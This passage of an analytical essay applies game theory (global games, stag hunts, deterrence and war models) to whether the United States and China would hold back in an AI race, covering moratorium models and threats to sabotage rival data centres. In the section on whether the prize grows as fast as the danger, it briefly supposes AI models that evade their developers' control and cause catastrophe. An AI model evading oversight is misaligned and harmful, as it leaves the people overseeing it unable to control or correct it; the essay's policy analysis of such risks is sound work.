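A large party helps because it commits its whole capacity at once, with no coordination problem inside it. The small parties know this, so they are more willing to join. Better information makes the large party more useful, because the others can rely more on it to join when the pause is feasible. Making the large party slightly larger does not always help, but Corsetti and colleagues show that the threshold is never lower with a large party than without one.

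The effect is much stronger if the large party moves first and the others can see what it does. If it has half of all capacity but much worse information than the rest, the pause holds at any requirement up to 85 per cent when it joins, but only up to 35 per cent when it stays out. If it is much better informed, the small parties copy it because of what it knows. It can then bring about any pause that is possible, and its size no longer matters.

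This seems encouraging for a field led by a few powerful states, but there are two problems with applying it to AI. The first is that Corsetti and colleagues assume the large trader wants the attack to succeed. They note that a large investor with wealth in the threatened currency would prefer no attack, and would make one less likely. The state with the most advanced AI may be in a similar position, since a pause could erase its lead.

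The other problem is that the model has one large player, whereas AI has two leading states. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each leader has 40 per cent of capacity and smaller powers share the remaining 20 per cent. If the pause needs between 60 and 80 per cent, it holds when both leaders join and fails when either stays out, whatever the smaller powers do. The leaders then face the two-party version of the pause. At the cutoff, each puts even odds on the other joining, so both join if the cost is below 1/2. At a cost of 0.3 they can sustain a pause that needs 75 per cent of capacity, which a crowd of small parties could not. At a cost of 0.6 they both stay out, although a single state with their combined 80 per cent would go ahead. Concentrating capacity in two states therefore removes most of the coordination problem a crowd would face, but the two leaders must still coordinate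 with each other.

### When the pattern of errors matters

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner use much the same conditions as the restraint game, but they allow any number of players and several actions ordered from low to high, such as different speeds of AI development. A single outcome still survives when the errors in the players' signals are small, but unlike in the two-government game, which outcome survives may depend on the pattern of those errors.

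The outcome does not depend on that pattern if the players all have the same payoffs and each chooses between two actions. It is then the best response to the uniform belief, for any number of players. Morris and Shin check this with three players, two of whom have far more accurate signals than the third. None of the three then has a uniform belief at the cutoff, but the differences cancel out and the threshold is still the one given by the simple rule. The simple rule therefore holds for the many-party pause with equal members.

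The guarantee can fail with two players if each has four actions, even when their payoffs are identical. Two governments choosing among four speeds of development might therefore behave differently depending on the kind of mistakes their analysts make. The guarantee can also fail with two actions if there are three or more players with different payoffs. The large trader is an example, because the relative accuracy of its information moves the threshold.

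Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, work out exactly which outcomes some pattern of errors could produce when each player has two actions. In one of their examples, three players are arranged in a circle, and each cares more about one neighbour than the other. Suppose the players are states, and A worries most about B, B about C, and C about A. Restraint is worth 5 to a state if both rivals also show restraint, 4 if only the rival it worries about most does, 1 if only the other rival does, and nothing if neither does. Each state has an accurate private estimate of what it gives up by showing restraint.

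If the error pattern is the same for all three states, a state at the cutoff is equally likely to be the most willing to restrain, the least willing, or in the middle. If it is the most willing, it restrains alone and gets 0. If it is the least willing, both others restrain too and it gets 5. If it is in the middle, it has one partner, and it gets 4 if that partner is the rival it worries about most and 1 if it is the other rival. Restraint is therefore worth (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3 on average if the errors always make the more worrying rival the partner, and (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2 if they always make it the other one. If the errors are independent, each partner is equally likely and the average is 2.5.

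All three states restrain if the cost is below 2, and none does if it is above 3, whatever the pattern of errors. Between 2 and 3, an analyst who knew every payoff exactly would still need to know how the three states' errors tend to be related to predict what they will do.

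## How dangerous must AI look before both governments hold back?

In the restraint game, both governments hold back when their private estimates of the danger are above 7. With two governments and two actions, this threshold does not depend on the pattern of errors in their estimates. Joint restraint is already an equilibrium when the danger is above 4. Between 4 and 7, two governments with accurate estimates still race, even though each would have been willing to hold back if the other did.

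When neither government restrains, each loses 2θ, the combined harm from the two programmes. The loss is 10 at a danger of 5 and almost 14 just below the cutoff of 7. Just above the cutoff, the loss is zero because both restrain. AI that looks slightly less dangerous than the cutoff therefore does more expected harm than AI that looks much more dangerous.

### What moves the cutoff

The cutoff is halfway between the lone-racer gain, g, and the left-behind loss, l, which a government suffers only if it restrains alone. Governments with accurate signals almost always act alike, so their payoff is almost always 0 or −2θ, neither of which depends on g or l. But g and l still affect the cutoff equally, because a government whose estimate is right at the cutoff sees a one-in-two chance that its rival will race.

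Small changes in the left-behind loss, l, can therefore have large effects. If both governments build better defences against a more advanced rival, and this cuts l from 10 to 8, the cutoff falls from 7 to 6. At a danger of 6.5, both now hold back and each is 13 better off, although neither needs the defences.

A penalty of 2 for racing alone lowers g from 4 to 2 and also moves the cutoff to 6. The penalty makes joint restraint possible at lower levels of danger, because racing is now dominant only below 2. Better defences leave that border at 4 but make restraint dominant above 8 instead of 10.

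A government bears the danger from its rival's programme whether or not it races, so the cutoff reflects only the harm its own programme would do to its own country. If each government cared just as much about the harm its programme would do to the other country, restraint would avoid harm of 2θ instead of θ, and the cutoff would be 3.5.

### Governments with different stakes

The United States and China may have different amounts to gain or lose. Suppose government A has the usual payoffs, g = 4 and l = 10, while government B gains 6 by racing alone and loses 12 if left behind. Two governments like A would switch to restraint at a perceived danger of 7, and two like B at 9.

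When A faces B, the result of Carlsson and van Damme still selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, but even odds no longer identify it. Instead, the test compares what the two governments would lose by abandoning each equilibrium alone. Abandoning joint restraint would cost A θ − 4 and B θ − 6. Abandoning joint racing would cost them 10 − θ and 12 − θ. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one for which the two costs, multiplied together, give the larger number. The products are equal when

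θ = (10 × 12 − 4 × 6)/(22 − 10) = 8,

where 22 is the sum of the two losses and 10 is the sum of the two gains. With very accurate signals, both governments switch at about 8. At a danger of 7.5, A races even though it would have restrained against a government like itself, and each ends up 15 worse off than under joint restraint.

The cutoff is midway between 7 and 9 here because l exceeds g by 6 for both governments. In general, the cutoff is a weighted average, and the government with the smaller difference between l and g gets more weight because its choice depends less on what its rival does.

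If the stakes are too unequal, there is no shared cutoff. Suppose B gains 12 by racing alone and loses 18 by being left behind. Racing is then dominant for B at any danger below 12, while restraint is dominant for A above 10. Between 10 and 12, A restrains and B races, and each can predict this. At a danger of 11, A gets −21 because it loses its position and bears the danger from B's programme, but racing would give it −22.

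### A model of a moratorium on superintelligence

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. They used a model built for AI to study whether a moratorium could be in a state's own interest. In the model, two states each decide once whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains.

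In the model, one of the two states always gets superintelligence first. If the winner keeps control of it, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing at W = 1 and as much as the winner at W = 0. A winner that paused first is certain to keep control, but one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing it, in which case both states get −C. C is the harm from uncontrolled AI relative to the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

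In this model, a state that pauses keeps pursuing superintelligence by a slower, perfectly safe route. If two equal states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of winning.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning. The chance also depends on the capability gap, Δ (delta), which is how far one state is ahead, and on σ, which here measures how unpredictable the contest is. In earlier sections, σ measured the error in each government's private estimate of the danger. When this new σ is small, the state with the advantage nearly always wins, and when it is large, the contest is close to a coin toss. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their formulas always produce a winner. Neither state has any private signal in their model.

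They sort the possible situations into four "worlds":

- In Preemption, racing is the only equilibrium.
- In Trust, joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria, as in the middle range of the restraint game.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind it races.

Subversion matches the case in which A restrains and B races. For example, with W = 1, a contest uncertainty of 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states do the same thing. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe. In the same range, the laggard races whatever the leader does, because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

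### Treating the cost as a private estimate

Roussel and colleagues write that the outcome in the Trust world depends on diplomatic trust and on how states signal their intentions. They treat C as a fact and leave states' differing beliefs about it to future work. The theory of global games can fill this gap if each state has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of C. The calculations below apply the theory to their payoffs and are not results from their paper.

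For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and a contest uncertainty of 0.1, their expected-utility function gives these payoffs:

| What the two states do | Payoff to a state |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.695 − 0.123C |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.150C |

A lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time. A government does better by racing against a rival that pauses if C is below about 1.6, and against a rival that races if C is below about 8.9. So racing is dominant below 1.6 and pausing is dominant above 8.9. In between, there are two equilibria, one in which both governments race and one in which both pause.

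The game has a single threshold because pausing always becomes more attractive when the rival pauses or C rises, and because racing is best at very low C and pausing at very high C, whatever the rival does. A state whose signal is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race. It is also indifferent between the two, so its gains from pausing in each case must sum to zero. This gives 0.15C = 0.4375, so the cutoff is about 2.9. If C is 2.5, both states race and get 0.05 each, although they would have got 0.5 each if both had paused.

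The cutoff is much closer to 1.6 than to 8.9, whereas in the restraint game it was halfway between the borders. This is because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe in this model. If the rival pauses, pausing too cuts the risk of catastrophe from 12.3 per cent to zero. If the rival races, pausing cuts it only from 15 per cent to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win. Only a very high C makes such a small reduction worth the lower chance of winning. The larger reduction is the main influence on a state that thinks its rival may pause.

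The table shows how the results change with the assumptions, for two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage, W | Contest uncertainty | Risk from racing | Racing dominant below | Pausing dominant above | Global-games cutoff for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
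| 1 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 1.6 |

Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cutoff from 2.9 to 1.7. When the loser still gets some of the benefits of its rival's AI, each government has less to fear from pausing alone and less to gain from racing alone. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for a moratorium, as does greater uncertainty about who would win the race. That uncertainty changes the payoffs, because racing gives less of an advantage when the result is closer to a coin toss. Errors in the private estimates of C don't change the payoffs, and the cutoff stays the same as those errors shrink.

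Roussel and colleagues' 15 per cent risk is a rough assumption based on surveys of researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction in these surveys are often around 5 per cent, while an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The cutoff is 3.8 at a 5 per cent risk and 1.6 at 30 per cent. The range in which both outcomes are equilibria changes far more than the cutoff does. At a 30 per cent risk, pausing becomes dominant only when a catastrophe is 21 times as bad as a safe win is good, because under the model's assumptions a riskier race is also a faster one and a state that pauses alone almost never wins.

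A moderate lead barely raises the cutoff. With a capability gap of 0.1, the leader wins 73 per cent of contests in which both states do the same thing. The cutoff rises only from 2.9 to 3.0, even though the laggard needs much more reassurance than the leader. At the new cutoff, the leader will pause if it sees a 16 per cent chance that the laggard will, while the laggard needs to see an 84 per cent chance that the leader will.

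Applying global games to C also requires assuming that the governments' private estimates are of the same thing, but C is partly a value judgement. Two governments could agree about everything a runaway AI would do and still disagree about how bad that is compared with winning. Their stakes would then be unequal, as with A and B, and better evidence would not resolve the disagreement.

### The dispute over which game this is

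Many people in AI policy debates think racing is better at any level of danger, which would make these cutoffs irrelevant. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum essay from August 2026, quotes two of them before arguing against them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas those who fear AI most believe that building a superintelligence is the same as using it. If so, a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 per cent.

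Formal models also start from this position. A report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth but each side sabotages the other. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses a model of preemption, in which each side tries to act before the other, to explain why both countries are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

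On the other side, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make cooperation dominant and contradict their text.)

The two sides mostly agree that racing is the best reply to a rival that races. They disagree about whether a state would do better by racing alone than under joint restraint, which in the restraint game means whether g is larger than θ.

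*Against racing to AGI* shows how much depends on this one comparison. Its first payoff table, which represents the view of those who favour racing, is a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for a lone racer, 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each for joint racing and 0 for a state left behind. The paper then lowers the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Racing stops being strictly dominant only when the lone racer's payoff also falls from 4 to 3. The paper's reason for that reduction is that being first may not bring lasting dominance, since a small lead might not be enough and rivals could steal the leading model or attack the data centres that run it.

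Even with this change, a state never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way against a rival that restrains, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. If the rival is equally likely to race or restrain, restraint is better only if the lone racer's payoff is below 2. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers not to attach much weight to the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but what two governments with private estimates will do in a stag hunt depends on the size of the differences between payoffs.

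### Does the prize grow as fast as the danger?

The analysis so far assumes that g and l stay fixed as the danger rises, but Aschenbrenner's argument challenges this. He expects that governments that take AI seriously enough to worry about its safety will also realise that economic and military predominance is at stake. If he is right, a worrying test result would be evidence of power as well as danger, and would raise g and l along with θ.

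If g is 4 and l is 10 when θ is zero, and each rises by half a point for every extra point of danger, the cutoff is 14 instead of 7. If each rises by a full point, g is always 4 above θ and l is always 10 above it, so racing is dominant at every level of danger. The claim that no amount of danger could make governments hold back assumes that g and l rise in this second way.

Katzke and Futerman start from the same link between power and danger but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower's military would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Rivals that saw it coming might go to war to stop it, and whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions. On their account, θ grows faster than g, so if the prize is large enough to justify a race, winning is too dangerous.

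The last of Root's models gives a similar result. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the competition worse when added, but adding cumulative existential risk could create the conditions for cooperation.

Nobody has measured whether AI's danger grows faster than the advantage it offers, and the answer may differ between kinds of danger. A model that is better at designing weapons offers more military advantage and more potential for harm. Evidence that a model evades its developers' control raises the danger without obviously increasing the advantage, so it gives a government a clearer reason to hold back.

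### How bad is it to be left behind?

If the race is a stag hunt, what governments do depends heavily on how much a government loses if it holds back while its rival races. This loss gets less attention in the dispute than the gain from racing alone.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a state a payoff of 0 for joint restraint, a positive payoff for winning with a safe AI, an equally large negative one for losing to a safe AI, and a worse one for doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom reaches 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. In this model, these thresholds do not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of losing never turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

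The fear of losing affects which equilibrium is less risky. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that sees a 50 per cent chance of its rival racing should race until the chance of doom reaches 18 per cent. That threshold rises to 22 per cent if losing is twice as bad as winning is good. Between 10 per cent and these thresholds, an agreement could hold in principle, but each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back.

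These even-odds figures are not full global-games cutoffs. In the essay's game, racing is the best reply to racing at any chance of doom below 100 per cent, so there is no region where restraint is dominant and the elimination can't start from that end. A reply below the essay suggests that such a region could exist if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, because a state would then have reason not to build AI even when its rival did. The restraint game has this feature, because each racing programme adds its own danger.

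Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about trust. They argue that a treaty could work even if checks on compliance were far from perfect, because the better off both states are cooperating than racing, the less confident each needs to be that the other will cooperate. With the payoffs in their model, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

The required confidence also depends on l. In the restraint game at a danger of 8, raising l from 10 to 16 doubles the required confidence from one third to two thirds, even though joint restraint remains 16 better than joint racing.

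In their payoff table, being left behind is only slightly worse than a joint race, but their assumptions about states suggest it would be much worse. They assume that states care above all about their own survival, and that being at an adversary's mercy is as bad as losing control of AI. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. They conclude that the United States would build it.

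The restraint game gives the same answer if l equals the full harm of a catastrophe and g is zero. With a 10 per cent risk, a government needs to be 90 per cent sure that its rival will restrain, so 80 per cent is not enough. Two such governments with accurate private estimates would both hold back only if each programme's risk of catastrophe were above 50 per cent, the same figure that Ash used. If being left behind were only a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, they would hold back above 5 per cent. Two governments that agree about the evidence on AI can therefore need very different amounts of evidence before they hold back, if one thinks foreign domination is as bad as extinction and the other thinks it is far less bad.

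The loss also depends on how long a government must hold back before it can change course. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with two AI firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. A firm with a slight lead gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once. If it slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival is still racing and starts racing again, it gets 0.340. If the rival slows down too, their formulas give the firm about 0.37. The firm should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than about one in six. It loses little by trying because it can quickly tell if its rival has kept racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for some time before releasing them.

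## What has the theory shown about surprise attack and deterrence?

In the restraint game, a government may race because it wants an advantage over a rival that holds back, or because it fears that the rival is already racing. Countries can go to war for similar reasons. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrated the second reason with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

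Schelling asked whether the fear of surprise attack could grow even when both sides calculate correctly. A temptation too small to justify an attack might increase as each side allows for the other's fear, then for the other's fear of its own fear, and so on. He first gave each layer of fear its own probability, but nothing connected the layers, so a player would have had to guess each one. In a global game, a player can work out all the layers from one private signal and a known pattern of errors.

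Schelling then supposed that both sides know the chance that the other will attack for no good reason, perhaps by accident. If peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack h, suffering one −h, and a simultaneous attack 0, each side should wait as long as the chance of an irrational attack is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5 and the chance is 20 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 80 per cent, both attack immediately. Fear doesn't build up gradually, because each side can allow for a known risk once, as with reckless leaders in the restraint game.

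Schelling did find a spiral in warning systems. A system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and demanding less evidence makes the first error rarer but the second more common. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will usually accept weaker evidence before it responds. That makes its own mistaken attack more likely, which gives the other side a reason to do the same. Two similar sides might both prefer to have no warning systems at all, but neither could check how long the other would wait for certainty in an emergency. Schelling thought it might be more practical for each side to make its own forces visibly worse at surprise attack, or even to pay for better warning systems on the other side.

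### Greed and fear as motives for war

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) model the fear of surprise attack as a global game. Two armed groups choose between peace and attack in each period. If both choose peace, each gets that period's benefit and they choose again. If either attacks, war begins and neither group chooses again. A group then gets F if it attacked a peaceful opponent, W if both attacked, and S if it suffered a surprise attack. F is larger than W, and W is larger than S, so striking first always carries an advantage.

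Let V be the value of permanent peace, with later benefits counting for less than earlier ones. For example, if a group values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, a benefit of 1.5 per period gives V = 15.

When V is common knowledge, peace is an equilibrium if V is at least F. A group that trusts its opponent to stay peaceful only needs to compare the payoff from lasting peace, V, with the payoff from a successful surprise attack, F. The payoffs W and S don't matter, because neither group expects to be attacked.

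Now suppose that each group has a private, very accurate estimate of the current benefit of peace. A group whose estimate is right at the cutoff gives even odds that its opponent will attack. Peace is then worth ½V + ½S and attacking is worth ½F + ½W, so peace is better only if

V > F + W − S.

Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 12 (F), war is worth 5 (W) and being attacked by surprise is worth 2 (S). Peace can then last under common knowledge if it is worth at least 12, but slight private noise raises that threshold to more than 15. If peace is worth 14, each group prefers it to a successful surprise attack, but should stay peaceful only if it sees less than a 40 per cent chance of being attacked. At even odds each group attacks, so both get 5 instead of 14.

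Chassang and Padró i Miquel call F − V, a group's gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, the predatory motive, which reflects greed. They call W − S, its gain from attacking an opponent that is about to attack, the preemptive motive, which reflects fear. In the example with V = 14, the predatory motive is −2 and the preemptive motive is 3, so a group would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent, but that loss is smaller than its gain from attacking an opponent that is about to attack. Only the predatory motive matters when the groups have common knowledge, but both matter when they have private estimates, even if the errors are so small that a surprise attack on a peaceful group almost never happens.

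The condition shows when peace can survive, but it doesn't guarantee peace, because attacking in every period remains an equilibrium at any V.

### Weapons, inequality and peacekeepers

Strategists usually argue that weapons deter attack by making war more damaging. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that the evidence is mixed: nuclear weapons probably helped to prevent a direct war between the superpowers, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The invented payoffs below illustrate how their model can explain both outcomes.

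| Situation | F | W | S | Peace needs, with common knowledge | Peace needs, with private noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| Both sides acquire more guns | 11 | 4 | −2 | 11 | 17 |
| Both sides acquire nuclear weapons | −20 | −21 | −22 | −20 | −19 |
| Peacekeepers will arrive late | 12.5 | 7 | 6 | 12.5 | 13.5 |

More guns make war worse for everyone, so F falls and the predatory motive weakens. But guns do the most harm to a group caught unprepared. In the example, S falls by 4 while F and W fall by 1, so the fear of being attacked grows more than the predatory motive weakens, and peace needs a value of 17 instead of 15. Nuclear weapons, in sufficient numbers, destroy both sides whoever fires first, so there is little to gain from striking first and almost any peace is good enough. This second result assumes that the gap between W and S is smallest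 when arsenals are very large. A weapon that could destroy the other side's arsenal before that side could use it would violate this assumption.

Unequal strength can also help keep the peace when the two sides act on private, noisy signals. The stronger side then has less to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side knows that striking first would hardly improve its prospects. With common knowledge, unequal strength only makes peace harder to keep, because the stronger side gains more from attacking.

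When the sides are unequal, peace requires V to exceed both sides' values of F. As with governments that have different stakes, there is also a condition on products: (V − F₁)(V − F₂) must exceed (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂). Suppose that F, W and S are 13, 10 and 9 for the stronger side and 3, 1 and 0 for the weaker one. V must then be about 13.1 for peace, compared with 15 for the equal sides in the table's first row. If the weaker side had so few weapons that the stronger side's F rose to 16, V would have to exceed 16. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore favour restrained superiority over a complete monopoly of force.

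Their third result concerns outsiders who promise to stop a war and impose a settlement. With common knowledge, promising to arrive late encourages war more than promising never to come, because an attacker can enjoy its early gains and escape a long conflict. With private noise, the late promise also reassures a group that fears a surprise attack, because the settlement will leave it no worse off than if it had struck first. In the table, late peacekeepers raise F by 0.5 but cut W − S from 3 to 1. They help most when the first attacker's advantage would otherwise last or grow. If the victim could recover and retaliate effectively, late intervention can still make war more likely.

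### The two motives in the restraint game

In the restraint game, the predatory motive is the gain from racing alone minus the danger (g − θ), while the preemptive motive is the loss from being left behind minus the danger (l − θ). When g is 4, l is 10 and the danger is 6, the predatory motive is −2 and the preemptive motive is 4, so two governments with private estimates of the danger race out of fear of being left behind.

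Greater danger weakens both motives for racing, whereas in the war model a more valuable peace weakens only the predatory motive. A group that expects an attack therefore does better to attack however valuable peace is, but a government should show restraint when the danger is above 10, even if it is certain that its rival will race.

The previous calculations treated better defences only as a cut in l. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, point out that a missile shield reduces a country's fear of surprise attack but also protects it from retaliation if it attacks first. That protection lasts for the whole war, while the reduction in fear concerns only the opening strike. For countries that care enough about the future, a shield therefore tends to make peace harder to sustain, unless it is far more useful against a surprise attack than in the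 war that follows.

A treaty works better if the ally helps a country only after an unprovoked attack, because this condition weakens the preemptive motive without strengthening the predatory one. But the ally has to know who attacked first.

For AI, protection against a more advanced rival's cyberattacks would lower l, but it might also raise g by letting a government race with less fear of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military capabilities. If the war model applies, the effect of such measures on restraint depends partly on how much they would also protect a country that chose to race. Other countries could avoid this problem by promising to supply chips or models to a government that had restrained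 and fallen behind, provided they could tell who had restrained.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend a plan for deterring an AI race. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argued that a great power would try to stop a rival from using superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missile strikes on data centres. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

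Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are feasible because frontier AI needs very large data centres, which governments can't easily hide underground, and depends on fragile supply chains. Most AI companies' security is also weak.

In the restraint game, suppose that the threat of sabotage lowers a lone racer's gain, g, from 4 to 1 and its restrained rival's loss, l, from 10 to 7, because the racer may lose its project. The cutoff then falls from 7 to 4. At a danger of 5, two governments with accurate estimates would have raced and got −10 each without the threat, but now both restrain and get 0, and neither has to carry out its threat.

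This calculation assumes that sabotage reduces the racer's advantage but leaves the danger unchanged, whereas sabotage that stopped a project would remove both. Suppose each racing project independently has a chance q of being stopped this way. A lone racer's gain and the danger it creates then shrink in the same proportion, so racing alone is still worthwhile whenever θ is below 4. But racing becomes a less reliable defence against a racing rival, because a government's own project may fail while the rival's survives. The cutoff is 7 − 3q, which is 5.5 if sabotage works half the time and never falls below 4.

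Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. In the restraint game, their argument holds for the temptation to race alone, but the threat can still help between 4 and 7 because it reduces the fear of being left behind. To deter a lone racer below 4, a government would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined racer, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less risky methods of development.

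A government could also gain from striking first with sabotage, since one that can disable its rival's data centres may do so to protect its own lead. If this raises g from 4 to 7 and l from 10 to 13, the cutoff rises from 7 to 10. A capability that helps whoever strikes first is like the guns in the war model, while one that lets neither side gain from surprise is more like a large nuclear arsenal.

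*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and have enough ability to sabotage them. Both conditions could change. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and cyber defences might make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government that expected to lose its ability to sabotage a rival's projects might also decide to sabotage them while it still could.

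### Detection and escalation

A threat to sabotage a racing rival works only if a government can tell that its rival is racing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that detecting a race is harder than the plan's proponents admit. AI capabilities are difficult to count or measure, and a sudden advance could catch a government off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their plan. They propose inspecting data centres and developing ways to verify where chips are.

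Their answer is right about the source of the problem, but a policy of sabotage gives governments more ways to act on a mistake. Both of Schelling's errors matter here. If a government detects only half of all races, a threat that would otherwise remove 3 from g and l removes only 1.5, and the cutoff falls only to 5.5 instead of 4. A more sensitive system would catch more races but would also mistake restraint for racing more often, so the most sensitive system is not always the best deterrent. Suppose a government that restrains still expects to lose 2 through mistaken sabotage, and a government that races avoids that extra loss. Restraint then becomes less attractive by 2 whatever the rival does, and the cutoff would be 6 even with perfect detection of real races.

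The risk that sabotage could escalate to war makes racing less attractive, but it also makes the threat of sabotage riskier to carry out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an apparently harmless activity. It adds that either might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, and compares this to the risks the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

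Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on a ladder of responses that begins with minor disruption, so that early steps serve as warnings. They also think exact red lines are unnecessary. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reviews these arguments for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He notes that a leader could expand its computing capacity in many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it causes that delay,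 a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. These are personal judgements, but they show how deterrence by sabotage could fail even if each step is more likely than not.

They also affect how much g and l fall. A threat that a rival thinks has a one-in-four chance of succeeding reduces them much less than one it thinks is certain to succeed. Delaney adds that even a successful regime would need verification to last, because without it each side would be under pressure to defect first.

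*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. Assurance aims to reduce fear without giving either side a new means of attack, but it does less to reduce the predatory motive.

### How far a model of war applies to AI

The basic result carries over to AI well, but some of the others depend on features of war that AI may not share.

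One deterrent to surprise attack is the ability to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear model, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p, where I is the cost of the strike, D is the destruction from retaliation and p is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 102 if p is one half, and 910 if p is one tenth. A country that can reliably retaliate can therefore wait safely. The paper assumes that a country that loses the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence) cannot retaliate, and that waiting does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe.

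That last assumption is the main difference from the restraint game, in which each government that holds back removes the danger from its own programme. If a catastrophe is equally likely with one racer or two, a government gains no safety by restraining while its rival races. The restraint game's assumption seems more plausible if accidents can happen in either country's programme, while the equal-risk assumption is more plausible if the leader will build a dangerous system first whatever the follower does.

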